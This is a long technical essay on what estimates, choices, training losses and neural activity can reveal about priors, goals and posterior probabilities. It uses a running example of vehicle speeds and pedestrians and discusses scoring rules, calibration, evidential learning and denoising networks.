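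Estimates alone do not determine the goal or the prior. Gribonval and Nikolova describe a theorem by Burger and Lucka for smooth, convex penalties. Under mild conditions, the penalised estimate minimises the expected value of a particular cost under the prior that the penalty suggests. The same outputs can therefore be the most probable values under one prior, the best estimates under that prior for an unusual cost, and sometimes the posterior means under a different prior. Gribonval and Nikolova find the unusual cost unsatisfying because it depends on the prior, which makes the goal depend on prior beliefs.

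### Varying the noise

Gribonval's result holds at one noise level at a time. Liu found that no single penalty works at two noise levels when only the weight of the squared-error term changes, if the prior is confined to a bounded range and doesn't put all its probability on one value. This is true even if the penalty is irregular or has several minima. A Gaussian prior, which is unbounded, does have a penalty that works at every noise level.

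Liu's proof also gives a check that we could run on a trained network. For a reading of 30 mph in fog, with a noise variance of 400, the posterior mean on the road with tractors and cars is 22.4 mph. The noise variance in clear air is 100, a quarter as large, so we move the reading three quarters of the way towards 22.4, to 24.3 mph, and present it in clear air. A system with one fixed penalty that output 22.4 mph in fog must do so again, but the posterior mean for the new reading is 24.1 mph. To run the check, we need to know only the ratio of the two noise variances.

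The difference can be much smaller. In Liu's numerical example, which corresponds to noise variances of 200 and 300 on the same road, the estimates from a compromise penalty were within about 0.24 mph (root mean square) of the posterior mean at both noise levels. Few behavioural experiments could detect a difference that small. Experiments would do better with noise levels that are far apart and a prior that is clearly not a bell curve.

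A system that fails the check isn't doing MAP estimation with a fixed prior and Gaussian noise of the stated variances. But the failure doesn't show that the system uses probabilities, since a stored table of posterior means would fail in the same way.

### From choices to a prior

Good choices depend on the spread of the posterior, so choices might seem to reveal more than estimates do. A family of results called complete class theorems shows how much choices can reveal about the generative model and the goal.

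The statistician Abraham Wald, who proved the first of these theorems in the 1940s, compared decision rules by their risk, the expected loss in each possible state of the world. Suppose a pedestrian can safely cross in front of a tractor, gaining 1 point, but always gets hit when crossing in front of a car, losing 9 points. Waiting scores 0. The pedestrian crosses whenever the reading is below 10 mph, and the noise variance is again 100. If the vehicle is a tractor, the reading is above 10 mph half the time, and the pedestrian misses out on 0.5 points on average. If it is a car, the reading is below 10 mph 2.3% of the time, and the pedestrian loses 0.2 points on average.

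This rule is admissible, which means that no other rule has a risk at least as low in every state and strictly lower in one. We can plot every rule as a point, with its risk for tractors on one axis and its risk for cars on the other. Because the pedestrian could toss a coin to choose between two rules, the points form a region without dents. Admissible rules lie on its lower-left edge, and at any point there a straight line can touch the region without crossing it. The slope of the line gives the odds of a prior under which the rule has the lowest average risk, which makes it a Bayes rule. Here, that prior gives cars a probability of 45%.

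With finitely many states and finite losses, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule, and every Bayes rule is admissible if its prior gives each state some probability. For larger problems, *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (Wald, 1947) showed that under weak conditions, every decision rule has a Bayes rule that does at least as well in every state. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) gives the conditions for one of Wald's theorems, including a unique best rule for each prior, probabilities and losses that vary continuously, and a closed and bounded set of states.

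Without such conditions, an admissible rule need not be a Bayes rule. If the true speed could be any real number, reporting the camera's reading unchanged is admissible under squared error, but the reading is not the posterior mean under any prior, since every prior pulls the estimate at least slightly away from it. As a bell-curve prior widens, its estimate approaches the reading but never equals it. A flat prior over the whole line gives the reading exactly, but that prior has an infinite total. Duanmu and Roy prove that every admissible rule is a Bayes rule if the states are restricted to a bounded, closed range and the risks vary continuously with the state. Under those conditions, a rule is a Bayes rule exactly when no other rule beats it by some fixed margin in every state.

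Lippl and colleagues support model indeterminacy with the complete class theorem, which they describe as covering any decision rule that is not suboptimal for every possible state of the world. Read literally, that condition would exclude our pedestrian, who would do better by always crossing if the vehicle is a tractor and never crossing if it is a car. Admissibility requires only that no single rule improve on the pedestrian's in both cases. Their description also omits the infinite problems in which admissible rules have no prior.

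The theorem takes the losses and the likelihood as given and lets only the prior vary, so some choices can't be justified by any prior. For example, a pedestrian who crosses only when the reading is above 30 mph does worse in both states, and therefore under any prior, than one who crosses only when it is below 10. If we can also choose the likelihood, we can justify the habit, because it makes sense for someone who thinks the camera gives low readings for fast vehicles.

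With that much freedom, we don't need a theorem to show that any rule assigning one action to each reading is optimal under some model. If the hidden cause is "which action is best here", and each reading occurs only when the action the rule assigns to it is best, then the posterior puts all its probability on that action and the rule is optimal. This construction works for any system, including a thermostat or a broken traffic light. The complete class theorem is more informative because it gives a prior for a likelihood and loss that someone else has chosen. But neither result implies that the system computes a posterior or that the prior matches the actual mix of vehicles.

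### Trading beliefs against values

The prior of 45% depended on the value of −9 for being hit. If we change that value to −99, the same rule is optimal with a prior of 7%.

The same trade-off applies to each decision. A pedestrian who values being hit at −99 and a safe crossing at +1 crosses when the probability of a hit is below 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. Another pedestrian always thinks the odds of a hit are 11 times higher but values being hit at −9, so he crosses when he thinks the odds are below 1 to 9, and the two make identical choices.

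The expected utility of an action a, given a reading x, is the sum over states z of p(z|x) u(a, z). If we multiply the probability of each state by a positive number w(z), rescale the probabilities to sum to one, and divide the utilities by w(z), the factors cancel. The rescaling divides every action's expected utility by the same number, so the best action stays the same. In the example, w is 11 for a hit and 1 for a safe crossing. We can turn any set of beliefs into any other that rules out the same states in this way, provided we adjust the utilities.

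We cannot tell the pedestrians apart by giving them more evidence. They have different priors but the same likelihood, and both update correctly by Bayes' rule, so the factor of 11 carries over from the prior to every posterior.

Adding new payoffs in the form of bets would not help, because the recipe divides all utilities by w(z), including the value of money, and so no bet would distinguish the two pedestrians. Suppose each is offered a ticket that pays £1 if the vehicle would have hit them, when the first puts the probability of a hit at 1% and the second at 10%. If a pound were worth the same to them in every state, they would pay up to 1p and 10p respectively, which would reveal their beliefs. But a pound is worth only an eleventh as much to the second pedestrian if the vehicle would have hit them. For that pedestrian, the ticket's expected value is 0.1 × 1/11, or about 0.009, and each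 pound of the price has an expected cost of 0.9 + 0.1 × 1/11, or about 0.909, so they will also pay no more than 1p.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane made this point in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) with an agent who trades in dollars and yen while the exchange rate depends on the state of the world. The agent's trades imply one set of probabilities if we assume that a dollar has the same value in every state, and a different set if we assume that a yen does. We can't tell from the trades which currency to treat as constant.

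Zynda argued in *Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief* (2000) that choices don't even show that beliefs follow the rules of probability. We can replace each probability p with a degree of belief of 9p + 1, on a scale from 1 to 10. If two events that can't both happen have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3, their new values are 2.8 and 3.7, but the value for "one or the other" is 5.5 rather than their sum, 6.5. An agent could still use these numbers in a suitably altered decision rule and make the same choices as someone who maximises expected utility. Ordinary probabilities with expected utility are a simpler description, which gives a scientist a reason to prefer them but isn't evidence about what happens inside the agent.

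We could decide between the two pedestrians by requiring their beliefs to match the true frequencies. If hits occur 1% of the time in these conditions, only the pedestrian who believes the lower odds meets the requirement. Lippl and colleagues reject it because statisticians routinely work with wrong models and still use probabilities.

### Objectives and goals

A similar ambiguity affects attempts to work out what a learning system minimises. Bredenberg (2022), in *Normative theories of synaptic plasticity for representation and perceptual discrimination*, shows that neither the final connection strengths (weights) in a neural circuit nor the rule that changes them determines a unique objective. Let L be an objective, and let σ be any smooth function with a positive slope everywhere, such as multiplication by a positive constant. Weights that minimise L also minimise σ(L), and a learning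 rule that always moves the weights in a direction that lowers L also lowers σ(L).

All the objectives in this family rank the possible settings of the weights in the same order, so confusing them may not matter much. Other objectives share an optimum but rank the alternatives differently. Gribonval and Nikolova cite a theorem by Banerjee and colleagues that the posterior mean minimises the expected value of every Bregman divergence, a class of losses that includes squared error. For positive speeds, another member is z log(z/f) − z + f, where z is the true speed and f the prediction. For the earlier posterior with 60% on 20 mph and 40% on 40 mph, the best prediction is 28 mph under either loss. But if the prediction is 30 mph, this second loss is 1.9 when the true speed is 20 and 1.5 when it is 40, while squared error is the same in both cases. We therefore can't tell which of these losses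 a network was trained on if it reaches the optimum. A network too small to reach it would make different compromises under each loss, so its mistakes are more informative.

Bredenberg's second argument assumes only that the learning rule lowers the objective. If we knew that each step was a fixed multiple of the objective's steepest downward slope, and could observe the step from every setting of the weights, we could reconstruct the objective up to its scale and an added constant. Neuroscientists rarely know this about a synapse, but engineers know it about an artificial network because they wrote the loss function.

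Even if we know the loss, we may not know what goal the trained network has, or whether it has one. The training procedure uses the loss to evaluate the weights. Once training stops, the weights define a fixed function from inputs to outputs, and nothing in that function needs to refer to the loss. Suppose we reward a crossing robot for getting across safely, in a town where it is safe to cross exactly when the pedestrian signal is green. "Cross when it is safe" and "cross when the signal is green" earn the same reward throughout training. The two goals require different actions when a driver runs a red light while the pedestrian signal is green, and we cannot determine from the training record alone which goal the robot will follow.

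Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover a goal from behaviour by finding a reward function that would make an agent's observed actions optimal. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Ng and Russell pointed out that a reward of zero everywhere always fits, because it makes every action equally good. Many less trivial rewards usually fit too. Ng and Russell therefore added criteria for choosing among them, such as preferring rewards that make the observed action much better than the next best one.

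Their method assumes that the agent plans well. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that the problem is much harder without this assumption. They split behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into actions. A pedestrian who waits for every car might want to stay alive and plan perfectly. The same pedestrian might want to be hit but always choose the action that most frustrates this wish, or might have no preferences and simply follow a rule. We can't tell these explanations apart by observing more behaviour, because each pair of reward function and planner reproduces all of it. Choosing the simplest pair isn't a reliable solution either, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that some of the absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be. We also need assumptions about how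 people go wrong, and we can't get these from the behaviour itself.

Stronger assumptions do give partial answers. Suppose that the pedestrian chooses at random, with better actions more likely, according to

probability of crossing = 1/(1 + exp(−EU/τ))

where EU is the expected utility of crossing compared with waiting, and τ sets how random the choices are. Someone who crosses 73% of the time in a given situation then has an EU equal to τ. So inconsistent choices reveal how strong a preference is, which perfectly consistent ones would hide. But EU combines beliefs and values, and every w(z) that keeps its size unchanged fits equally well.

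Cao, Cohen and Szpruch applied this approach to long sequences of actions in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They assumed that the environment and the amount of randomness in the agent's choices are known. Many rewards still fit the agent's behavior in a single environment. But they could recover the reward up to a constant if the agent acts on the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or discounts the future at two different rates. They also assumed that the agent's beliefs about its environment are correct, which rules out any trade-off between beliefs and values.

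### What experiments on perception recover

Experiments on human perception have an advantage over the examples so far because the experimenter controls the actual speed of a pattern on a screen, while noise inside the observer makes the estimate vary each time the same pattern is shown. Suppose the two observers who assumed variances of (4, 4) and (100, 100) are each right about their own noise. Their average estimates are identical, but the standard deviation of the estimates is 1 mph for the first and 5 mph for the second, so the experimenter could tell them apart by repeating each speed many times.

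Errors in reporting an estimate can spoil this. If the first observer reports with a dial and an unsteady hand adds an error with a standard deviation of 4.9 mph, the total spread is also 5 mph. The experimenter needs to measure the hand's error separately or use a task that avoids it.

In one such task, the observer judges which of two patterns moves faster. When both patterns are equally clear, the observer's estimates are the same rising function of the internal measurements, so the observer always chooses the pattern with the larger measurement, whatever the prior. These choices therefore depend only on the noise. The prior affects choices only when the patterns differ in clarity. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 5 mph for clear patterns and 10 mph for faint ones, and a faint pattern at 30 mph seems as fast as a clear one at 24 mph. If the prior centres on 20 mph, the slope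 of the faint pattern's estimate must be 0.4 times that of the clear one's, which requires a prior variance of 25. A second matching pair would also confirm the centre.

Stocker and Simoncelli's speed experiment used this type of comparison. In *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception* (2014), Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar tested how far such inferences can be trusted by asking which combinations of prior, noise and loss function would produce nearly the same data in a given experiment. In the speed task, the reconstructed components were fairly robust if a slow-speed prior was assumed. In a task where people estimate the length of a time interval, how well they could be recovered depended on the experimental design. This partly answers Bowers and Davis's complaint that Bayesian models can be adjusted to fit anything, because a well-designed experiment collects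 more than the average estimates that different priors can fit.

Recovering the loss function requires a design that produces skewed posteriors. If every posterior is a bell curve, the mean, the median and the most probable value are equal, so no amount of data can reveal which one the observer reports. With the 60/40 posterior, an observer minimising squared error reports the mean, 28 mph, while one minimising absolute error reports the median, 20 mph.

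A Bayesian observer's average error can point away from common values even when its prior favours them. *A unifying theory explains seemingly contradictory biases in perceptual estimation* (Hahn and Wei, 2024) showed that this error is a sum of separate effects. The prior attracts estimates towards common values, while other effects push them away from values that the senses encode very precisely and from the ends of the range. The senses often encode common values most precisely, so the effects of the prior and of precise encoding can pull in opposite directions. Experimenters therefore need a separate measure of precision to estimate either effect.

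These methods all assume that the observer knows how noisy their own senses are. If the observer in the comparison task overestimates both noise variances and the prior variance by a factor of four, the slopes of the estimates stay the same because they depend only on the ratios of these variances. The real noise is also unchanged, so every estimate and comparison comes out exactly as before, including its variability from trial to trial. Only the observer's posteriors change, becoming twice as wide. We could ask for confidence ratings or offer bets, but ratings require an assumption about how the observer uses the scale, and bets reintroduce the trade-off between beliefs and values.

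## When does training force a network's outputs to be posterior probabilities?

Estimates and choices left many interpretations open because someone had to supply a noise level, a prior or a set of values from outside the data. Some combinations of task and loss require no such addition. One particular number then minimizes the expected loss, and that number is a posterior probability no matter who interprets the network. This is the best reply to model indeterminacy, although it applies only to outputs.

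### One label and four losses

Suppose that 70% of the cars that give a certain reading are speeding. Label a speeding car 1 and any other car 0, and let f be the network's output for that reading. The expected squared error is

0.7(1 − f)² + 0.3f² = (f − 0.7)² + 0.21

which is smallest at f = 0.7. The expected cross-entropy is −0.7 log f − 0.3 log(1 − f). Its slope is (f − 0.7)/(f(1 − f)), which is negative below 0.7 and positive above it, so the minimum is again at 0.7.

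The expected absolute error is 0.7(1 − f) + 0.3f = 0.7 − 0.4f. This falls as f rises from 0 to 1, so the best output is 1. The hinge loss uses labels of +1 and −1, and the output f is a score. Between scores of −1 and +1, the expected loss is 0.7(1 − f) + 0.3(1 + f) = 1 − 0.4f, which also falls as f rises. Above +1, only the second term remains, and it rises with f, so the best score is +1.

If we replace 0.7 by any probability p, the slope of the last two losses between their end points is 1 − 2p. Every p strictly between one half and 1 therefore leads to the same output. Readings that mean a 51% and a 99% chance of speeding both give 1, so we can't tell them apart from the output.

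This result doesn't depend on rewriting the loss as a log-probability. With labels of 0 and 1, squared error has no generative model in the strict sense defined earlier, because the normalising total changes with f whatever weights we give the two labels. Its minimum is still exactly at the true probability. Doubling cross-entropy also breaks its match with a generative model, but the minimum stays at 0.7, and the network outputs 0.7 because 70% of those cars are speeding.

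The argument extends to every input because the expected loss over all the data is an average of the expected losses at each input. A network that can set each output separately therefore does best by giving the output that minimizes the expected loss at each input. In the earlier example, a network that receives the reading and the weather should output 0.92 for a reading of 30 mph on a clear day and 0.67 for the same reading in fog. Nobody has to write down a prior or a likelihood, since the mix of speeds in the data and the scatter of the readings take their place.

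### Which losses have this property?

Miller, Goodman and Smyth (1993), in *On Loss Functions Which Minimize to Conditional Expected Values and Posterior Probabilities*, found the general condition. They considered answers y anywhere between 0 and 1, and asked which losses always have their lowest expected value at the mean of y. For a 0/1 label, the mean is the probability of a 1. A smooth loss has this property exactly when its slope with respect to the prediction has the form

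slope = (f − y) G(f)

where G is positive and depends on the prediction but not on the answer.

The condition is sufficient because averaging the slope over y gives (f − mean of y) G(f), which is negative below the mean and positive above it, so the average loss is lowest at the mean. To show that the condition is also necessary, we let G depend on y as well as f. We then mix one answer below f with one above it, in the proportions that make f their mean. The average slope must be zero there, so G must be equal for the two answers. This holds for every such pair, so G can't depend on y.

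Squared error has G = 2 and cross-entropy has G = 1/(f(1 − f)). The fourth power of the error, which Miller and colleagues give as a failing case, has G = 4(f − y)², which depends on the label y. When the true probability is 0.7, the output that minimizes the expected loss is about 0.57. With 0/1 labels, we could still recover the posterior by cubing the output's odds, but we can't recover it from the outputs that absolute error and the hinge loss produce.

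With more than two labels, the network outputs a list of probabilities, q. A loss is a proper scoring rule if, whenever the labels follow a distribution p, no q has a lower expected loss than p. It is strictly proper if every other q has a higher expected loss. Cross-entropy, also called the log loss, is strictly proper, and so is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between q and a list with 1 for the correct label and 0 elsewhere. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) splits the expected loss into the expected loss of the best possible prediction and a remainder, the regret. For the log loss, the regret is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q, and for the Brier score it is the squared distance between them.

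### Capacity, data and optimisation

These results describe the minimum of an expected loss. A real network has limited flexibility, a finite training set and a training procedure that may stop short of the minimum.

Limited flexibility does the least harm. Miller and colleagues proved that if a loss satisfies their condition, a limited network trained on labels learns the same outputs as it would if trained on the true posteriors. Suppose a network's structure prevents it from using the weather, and readings of 30 mph are equally common on clear and foggy days. It can't output both posteriors, 0.92 and 0.67, so it outputs their average, about 0.80.

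Finite data are a more serious problem. The probabilities in Miller and colleagues' theorem are relative frequencies in the training set. If no two cars give the same reading, each of those frequencies is 0 or 1, and a network flexible enough to fit every label would output 0 or 1 for every training example. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) observes that one label at one input is not enough to estimate a probability. Learning then depends on the assumption that nearby inputs have similar probabilities. The network has to be flexible enough to fit the posterior without fitting every label, and the loss function doesn't guarantee this.

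Stopping early matters because the loss is rather flat near its minimum. If the true probability is 0.7 and the network outputs 0.6, the expected cross-entropy is 0.633, less than 4% above the minimum of 0.611. On real data we usually don't know the minimum, so we can't tell from the loss how far the outputs are from the true probabilities.

Xie (2025), in *How do we interpret the outputs of a neural network*, tested how closely the outputs of trained classifiers approach the posterior calculated with Bayes' rule from a known generative model. Each input was a single number x from one of two equally common classes, and x followed a bell curve within each class. The networks minimised cross-entropy on labelled examples.

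| Task | Class 1: mean, s.d. | Class 2: mean, s.d. | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0, 1 | 3, 1 | Nearly exact after 100 updates |
| Harder | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | Visible gaps after 100 updates, fairly accurate after 1,000 |
| Hardest | 0, 2 | 3, 1 | Still clearly wrong in places after 10,000 |

In the simple task, the posterior for class 2 is an S-shaped curve that crosses one half once. In the other two, it rises above one half and then falls below it again, because the wider bell curve of class 1 is higher at both extremes. In the hardest task, the network learned the first crossing but had trouble with the second. Xie suggests that the training data were too sparse there. Consistent with this, only about one example in 2,000 lies beyond the second crossing in the hardest task, compared with about one in 18 in the harder one. The networks came close to the posterior where examples were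 plentiful, so a test on typical inputs could miss the region where they did not.

Even if training makes the outputs match a posterior exactly, it doesn't determine which prior and likelihood produced that posterior. In the simple task, the posterior for class 2 is 1/(1 + exp(4.5 − 3x)), but two classes with means of −4.5 and 7.5 and standard deviations of 2 give the same formula. For photographs, where nobody knows the generative model, Xie calls the interpretation hypothetical: the outputs approximate the posterior we would calculate if we could find the model that generated the data.

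### Continuous targets

A 0/1 label is a special case because its mean determines its whole distribution. If the target is a car's speed, the output that minimizes expected squared error is the posterior mean, and the output that minimizes expected absolute error is a posterior median. Neither is enough to work out how probable each possible speed is.

An engineer can get more information about the posterior by changing the network's output. Dividing the speeds into bands and minimising cross-entropy leads to a posterior probability for each band. The network can instead output a mean and a standard deviation, trained by minimising the full negative logarithm of a Gaussian, including its normalising term. The best outputs are then the true mean and standard deviation of the posterior. They define the Gaussian closest to the posterior, but it can still be a poor fit. For the earlier posterior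 with 60% on 20 mph and 40% on 40 mph, the mean is 28 mph and the standard deviation is 9.8 mph, so the Gaussian is highest at 28 mph, a speed that no car in this example can have.

### Calibration

Researchers often check a network's probabilities by testing their calibration. Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, gives the standard definition for a 0/1 label:

P(y = 1 | f(x) = p) = p

Among all the inputs for which the network outputs 0.8, 80% should have the label 1. The usual measure of how far a network departs from this is the expected calibration error. To compute it, we sort the outputs into bins, take the gap between the average output and the frequency of 1s in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of outputs in it. If a network outputs 0.9 for 100 cars of which 80 are speeding, and 0.6 for 300 cars of which 180 are speeding, the gaps are 0.1 and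 0 and the calibration error is 0.025.

True posterior probabilities are calibrated, but calibrated outputs need not equal the posterior given the whole input. The network that ignored the weather gave 0.80 for readings of 30 mph, and 80% of those cars were speeding. A network that gives 0.5 for every car is calibrated too, because half the cars on this road exceed 20 mph. In the coin example from *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024), an output of 50% heads may be right because the coin is fair, or because the network can't distinguish two coins with opposite biases.

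They describe a calibrated output as the average of the true probabilities over a group of inputs that the network treats alike. It is therefore always the correct posterior for an observer who knows only which group the input belongs to. The network that always outputs 0.5 treats all inputs alike, so this observer knows nothing about the car. Anyone who claims that an output is a posterior therefore has to specify what information it depends on, as well as which variable it describes.

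A strictly proper scoring rule is a stricter test than calibration. For readings of 30 mph, ignoring the weather raises the expected squared error by about 0.015, even though the calibration error is zero. But we would notice the increase only by comparing the network with a better one.

### Uncertainty about the probabilities themselves

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that predicts from an X-ray whether a broken bone needs a cast. An output of 50% could mean that the scan is ambiguous, so that doctors would split evenly, or that the scan is clear to a doctor but the network can't classify it. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic, and a better network could remove only the second.

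Evidential deep learning methods train a single network to output a distribution Q over possible values of a probability θ, instead of one value. A narrow Q should mean that there is enough evidence to estimate θ precisely. The training data are still ordinary labels.

Bengs and colleagues showed in 2022 why the obvious losses fail. Suppose we average the squared error over θ drawn from Q. With a true probability of 0.7, the expected loss is

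(mean of Q − 0.7)² + variance of Q + 0.21

Any spread in Q raises the loss, so the best Q puts all its probability on one value. The network would then express complete certainty whether it had seen ten examples or ten million. If the loss is applied to the mean of Q instead, the spread doesn't affect it. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) proves that many different Qs then have the same loss, so training doesn't determine which one the network learns.

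Adding a penalty for moving away from a uniform Q produces some spread, the amount of which depends on the penalty's weight λ. In simulated coin tosses, Bengs and colleagues measured the spread by its entropy, which is 0 for complete certainty and about 10 bits for a uniform Q. After 100,000 tosses of a fair coin, the best Q had an entropy of 1.6 bits with λ = 0.1 and 4.9 bits with λ = 10. The results for a coin with a 5% chance of heads were almost identical.

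The same number of tosses determines the probability more precisely for the biased coin than for the fair one. After 10,000 tosses, Bayes' rule with a uniform prior gives an entropy of about 4.4 bits for the fair coin and 3.2 for the biased one. In the simulations, λ = 0.5 gave the right answer for the fair coin, but the biased coin required λ = 0.1. Choosing λ correctly would therefore require knowing roughly how biased the coin is.

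In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether some other loss could work and concluded that there seems to be no strictly proper scoring rule at this level. For single labels, none can exist. If our belief about θ is Q, the probability that the next label is 1 is the mean of Q. A narrow belief and a wide one with the same mean therefore give every output the same expected loss, so whatever output is best for one belief is also best for the other.

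One theorem in the January 2023 version of the paper is too strong. According to the theorem, if a continuous loss falls exactly when Q gives the observed label a higher average probability, the true belief can't even tie for the lowest expected loss. But with two labels, squared error on the mean of Q meets that condition, and the true belief always ties. Minimizing this loss still doesn't identify the true belief, because every other Q with the same mean ties too.

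Later work mostly supports the negative result. Jürgens and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on 100 resampled data sets and used the variation in their outputs as a reference for how uncertain a network should be. Evidential networks of the same size gave spreads that differed substantially from this reference, especially where there were no training data. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, discuss evidence that the epistemic uncertainty of such networks doesn't vanish even with infinite data. They conclude that these methods can help with practical tasks, such as spotting unfamiliar inputs, despite measuring uncertainty poorly.

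Johnson and colleagues found a way round the problem by changing the data. They collect two independent labels for each input and train a network on the pairs with ordinary cross-entropy. If θ varies among inputs that the network treats alike, then

P(both labels are 1) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

In the X-ray example, if the scans are ambiguous to the doctors, two doctors would both recommend a cast 25% of the time, so the variance is 0.25 − 0.5² = 0. If the scans are clear to the doctors but the network can't distinguish them, both recommend a cast 50% of the time, and the variance is 0.5 − 0.5² = 0.25. Single labels split evenly in both cases. On a set of images labelled by many people, this method estimated the network's errors more accurately than several existing techniques.

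Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea to k labels per input, with more labels giving more information about how θ is distributed. They acknowledge that some outcomes, such as whether a particular patient recovers, happen only once. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) shows that training a pair predictor on single labels doesn't help, because it can then estimate only the total uncertainty. The variance also measures only differences between inputs that the network fails to distinguish, not everything the network might be uncertain about.

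Hoarau proposes a test that needs only one label per input. Among inputs for which the network outputs the same Q, the frequency of 1s should equal the mean of Q. This is stricter than ordinary calibration, but it doesn't check whether the spread is right. If 70% of a group of cars are speeding, a narrow Q and a wide Q both pass if their mean is 0.7. Hoarau proves that in any network that passes, the spread carries no information about the label beyond what the mean provides.

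### What denoising networks learn

Squared error on a continuous target gives only a posterior mean, but in image denoising, posterior means reveal a whole distribution. An engineer adds Gaussian noise of known variance σ² to a clean image, and training minimises the squared error between the network's output and the clean image.

Tweedie's formula, which we used earlier to recover a prior from estimates, explains why this helps. Take a single quantity z with prior p(z) and a noisy reading x, and let g be the Gaussian density of the noise. The density of readings is

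p(x) = ∫ p(z) g(x − z) dz

When x changes, the slope of g(x − z) is g(x − z)(z − x)/σ². Differentiating p(x) and dividing by p(x) therefore gives

p′(x)/p(x) = ∫ [p(z) g(x − z)/p(x)] (z − x)/σ² dz

The part in square brackets is the posterior p(z|x), and the left-hand side is the slope of log p(x). So

slope of log p(x) = (posterior mean − x)/σ²

On the clear day, readings follow a bell curve centred on 20 mph with a variance of 50, so the slope of log p(x) at 30 mph is −10/50 = −0.2. Multiplying this slope by the noise variance of 25 gives −5, so the estimate moves from 30 to 25 mph, as before.

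For images, the slope becomes a gradient, which gives the direction in which the density of noisy images rises fastest. Diffusion models use this gradient repeatedly to turn random noise into images. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2023) shows that the error in the resulting density of clean images is at most a weighted total of the network's excess denoising error across all noise levels. A network that denoised optimally at every level would therefore determine the density completely.

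They also tested whether what such networks learn depends on the particular training images. They trained pairs of denoisers on non-overlapping sets of face photographs, then generated pictures from both networks starting from the same noise. With up to 100 training images, each network reproduced images from its own set. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces that did not resemble their training images, so the learned density hardly depended on which photographs were used.

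This is good evidence that the networks converge, but they could converge on the wrong density. The two networks had the same architecture, so they could share errors. Kadkhodaie and colleagues acknowledged this and tested denoisers on artificial images for which they roughly knew the best solution. The denoisers were close to optimal on images made of smooth regions with smooth edges. On some other types of image, they kept patterns of noise that an optimal denoiser would have removed.

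Whether a network's output is the correct posterior mean depends on which prior we use. A network trained on one photograph learns to output that photograph whatever noisy image it receives. This is exactly the posterior mean under a prior that gives that photograph a probability of 1. We call it memorisation because we wanted the prior for faces in general.

### Should we require the optimal model?

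Researchers who use ideal observers choose that distribution in advance. An ideal observer performs a task as well as possible given the available information, by applying Bayes' rule to the generative model that actually produced the data. Some researchers propose counting a system as probabilistic only if it supports inference under this optimal model. Researchers could then no longer invent a new prior whenever behaviour deviates from Bayes' rule, which would make the claim that a system is probabilistic testable.

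The results above make this proposal more attractive for artificial networks. In a task like Xie's, the experimenter knows the optimal posterior, and the loss gives reason to expect the outputs to approach it. Any remaining difference can show where the data or the training fell short.

Lippl and colleagues object that a system can reason probabilistically with the wrong model. Suppose a driver learned to judge speeds on a road where the average was 30 mph, with the same standard deviation of 5. After a clear-day reading of 30 mph on our road, this driver's posterior probability that the car is exceeding 20 mph is 0.998, but the correct figure is 0.92. The driver has followed Bayes' rule but would fail the test. A chess player who can't calculate every continuation may also reason about which positions will probably win, even though nothing in chess is random.

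They add that the main arguments for using probability don't require beliefs to match the world. The Dutch book argument, for example, shows that if someone's betting odds break the rules of probability, a bookmaker can sell them a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The driver's beliefs are wrong but consistent, so no bookmaker could sell the driver such a set.

Requiring the system only to come close to the optimal model doesn't help, because the driver's prior could be wrong by any amount. Outside the laboratory, the optimal model is also often unclear. In experiments, people combine sight and touch nearly optimally in some tasks, but often misjudge how common a signal is or how likely their own decisions are to be right. By this criterion, they would be probabilistic in the first case but not in the others, although their errors might come only from mistaken assumptions.

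Lippl and colleagues also argue that optimal behaviour isn't sufficient, since any flexible enough learner can acquire an optimal mapping from inputs to outputs. The theorems about proper scoring rules strengthen this objection, because they apply to anything that minimises the loss, however it works inside. For example, a table could list the fraction of past cars that were speeding for each combination of rounded reading and type of weather. With enough data, it would pass the ideal-observer test that the driver failed, without applying Bayes' rule.

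## Can recordings of activity tell uncertainty apart from what causes it?

A table of past frequencies can give the same outputs as a system that applies Bayes' rule, so many researchers study the activity that produces the outputs. Much of this work concerns the visual cortex, where experimenters have found activity that varies with how uncertain an animal or a person is about an image. These findings are hard to interpret because the activity may represent only what causes the uncertainty, a problem known as representational indeterminacy.

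### The car in the dark

Lippl and colleagues illustrate the problem with a pedestrian who distrusts an estimate of a car's speed because it is dark. We could say that the pedestrian is uncertain about the speed, or that the pedestrian has learned to discount such estimates in the dark. The second description requires a representation of darkness but not of uncertainty.

Suppose the speed network's camera has noise with a standard deviation of 5 mph in daylight, 7.5 at dusk and 10 at night. With the same prior as before, the standard deviation of the posterior is 3.5, 4.2 and 4.5 mph. If a hidden unit has an activity of 0 in daylight, 0.5 at dusk and 1 at night, a probe can convert that activity into the correct posterior standard deviation in all three conditions. But the unit could simply be tracking the light level, since a probe attached to a light meter could produce the same standard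 deviations.

Darkness here is a nuisance variable, a feature that affects how reliable the input is but is not what the system has to estimate. In vision experiments, the nuisance variable is usually contrast. People or monkeys judge the orientation of a grating (a pattern of parallel stripes), and the experimenter makes the task harder by making the stripes fainter. The experimenter could decode a full posterior over orientation even from neurons that carried only estimates of orientation and contrast.

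### Decoding uncertainty from the visual cortex

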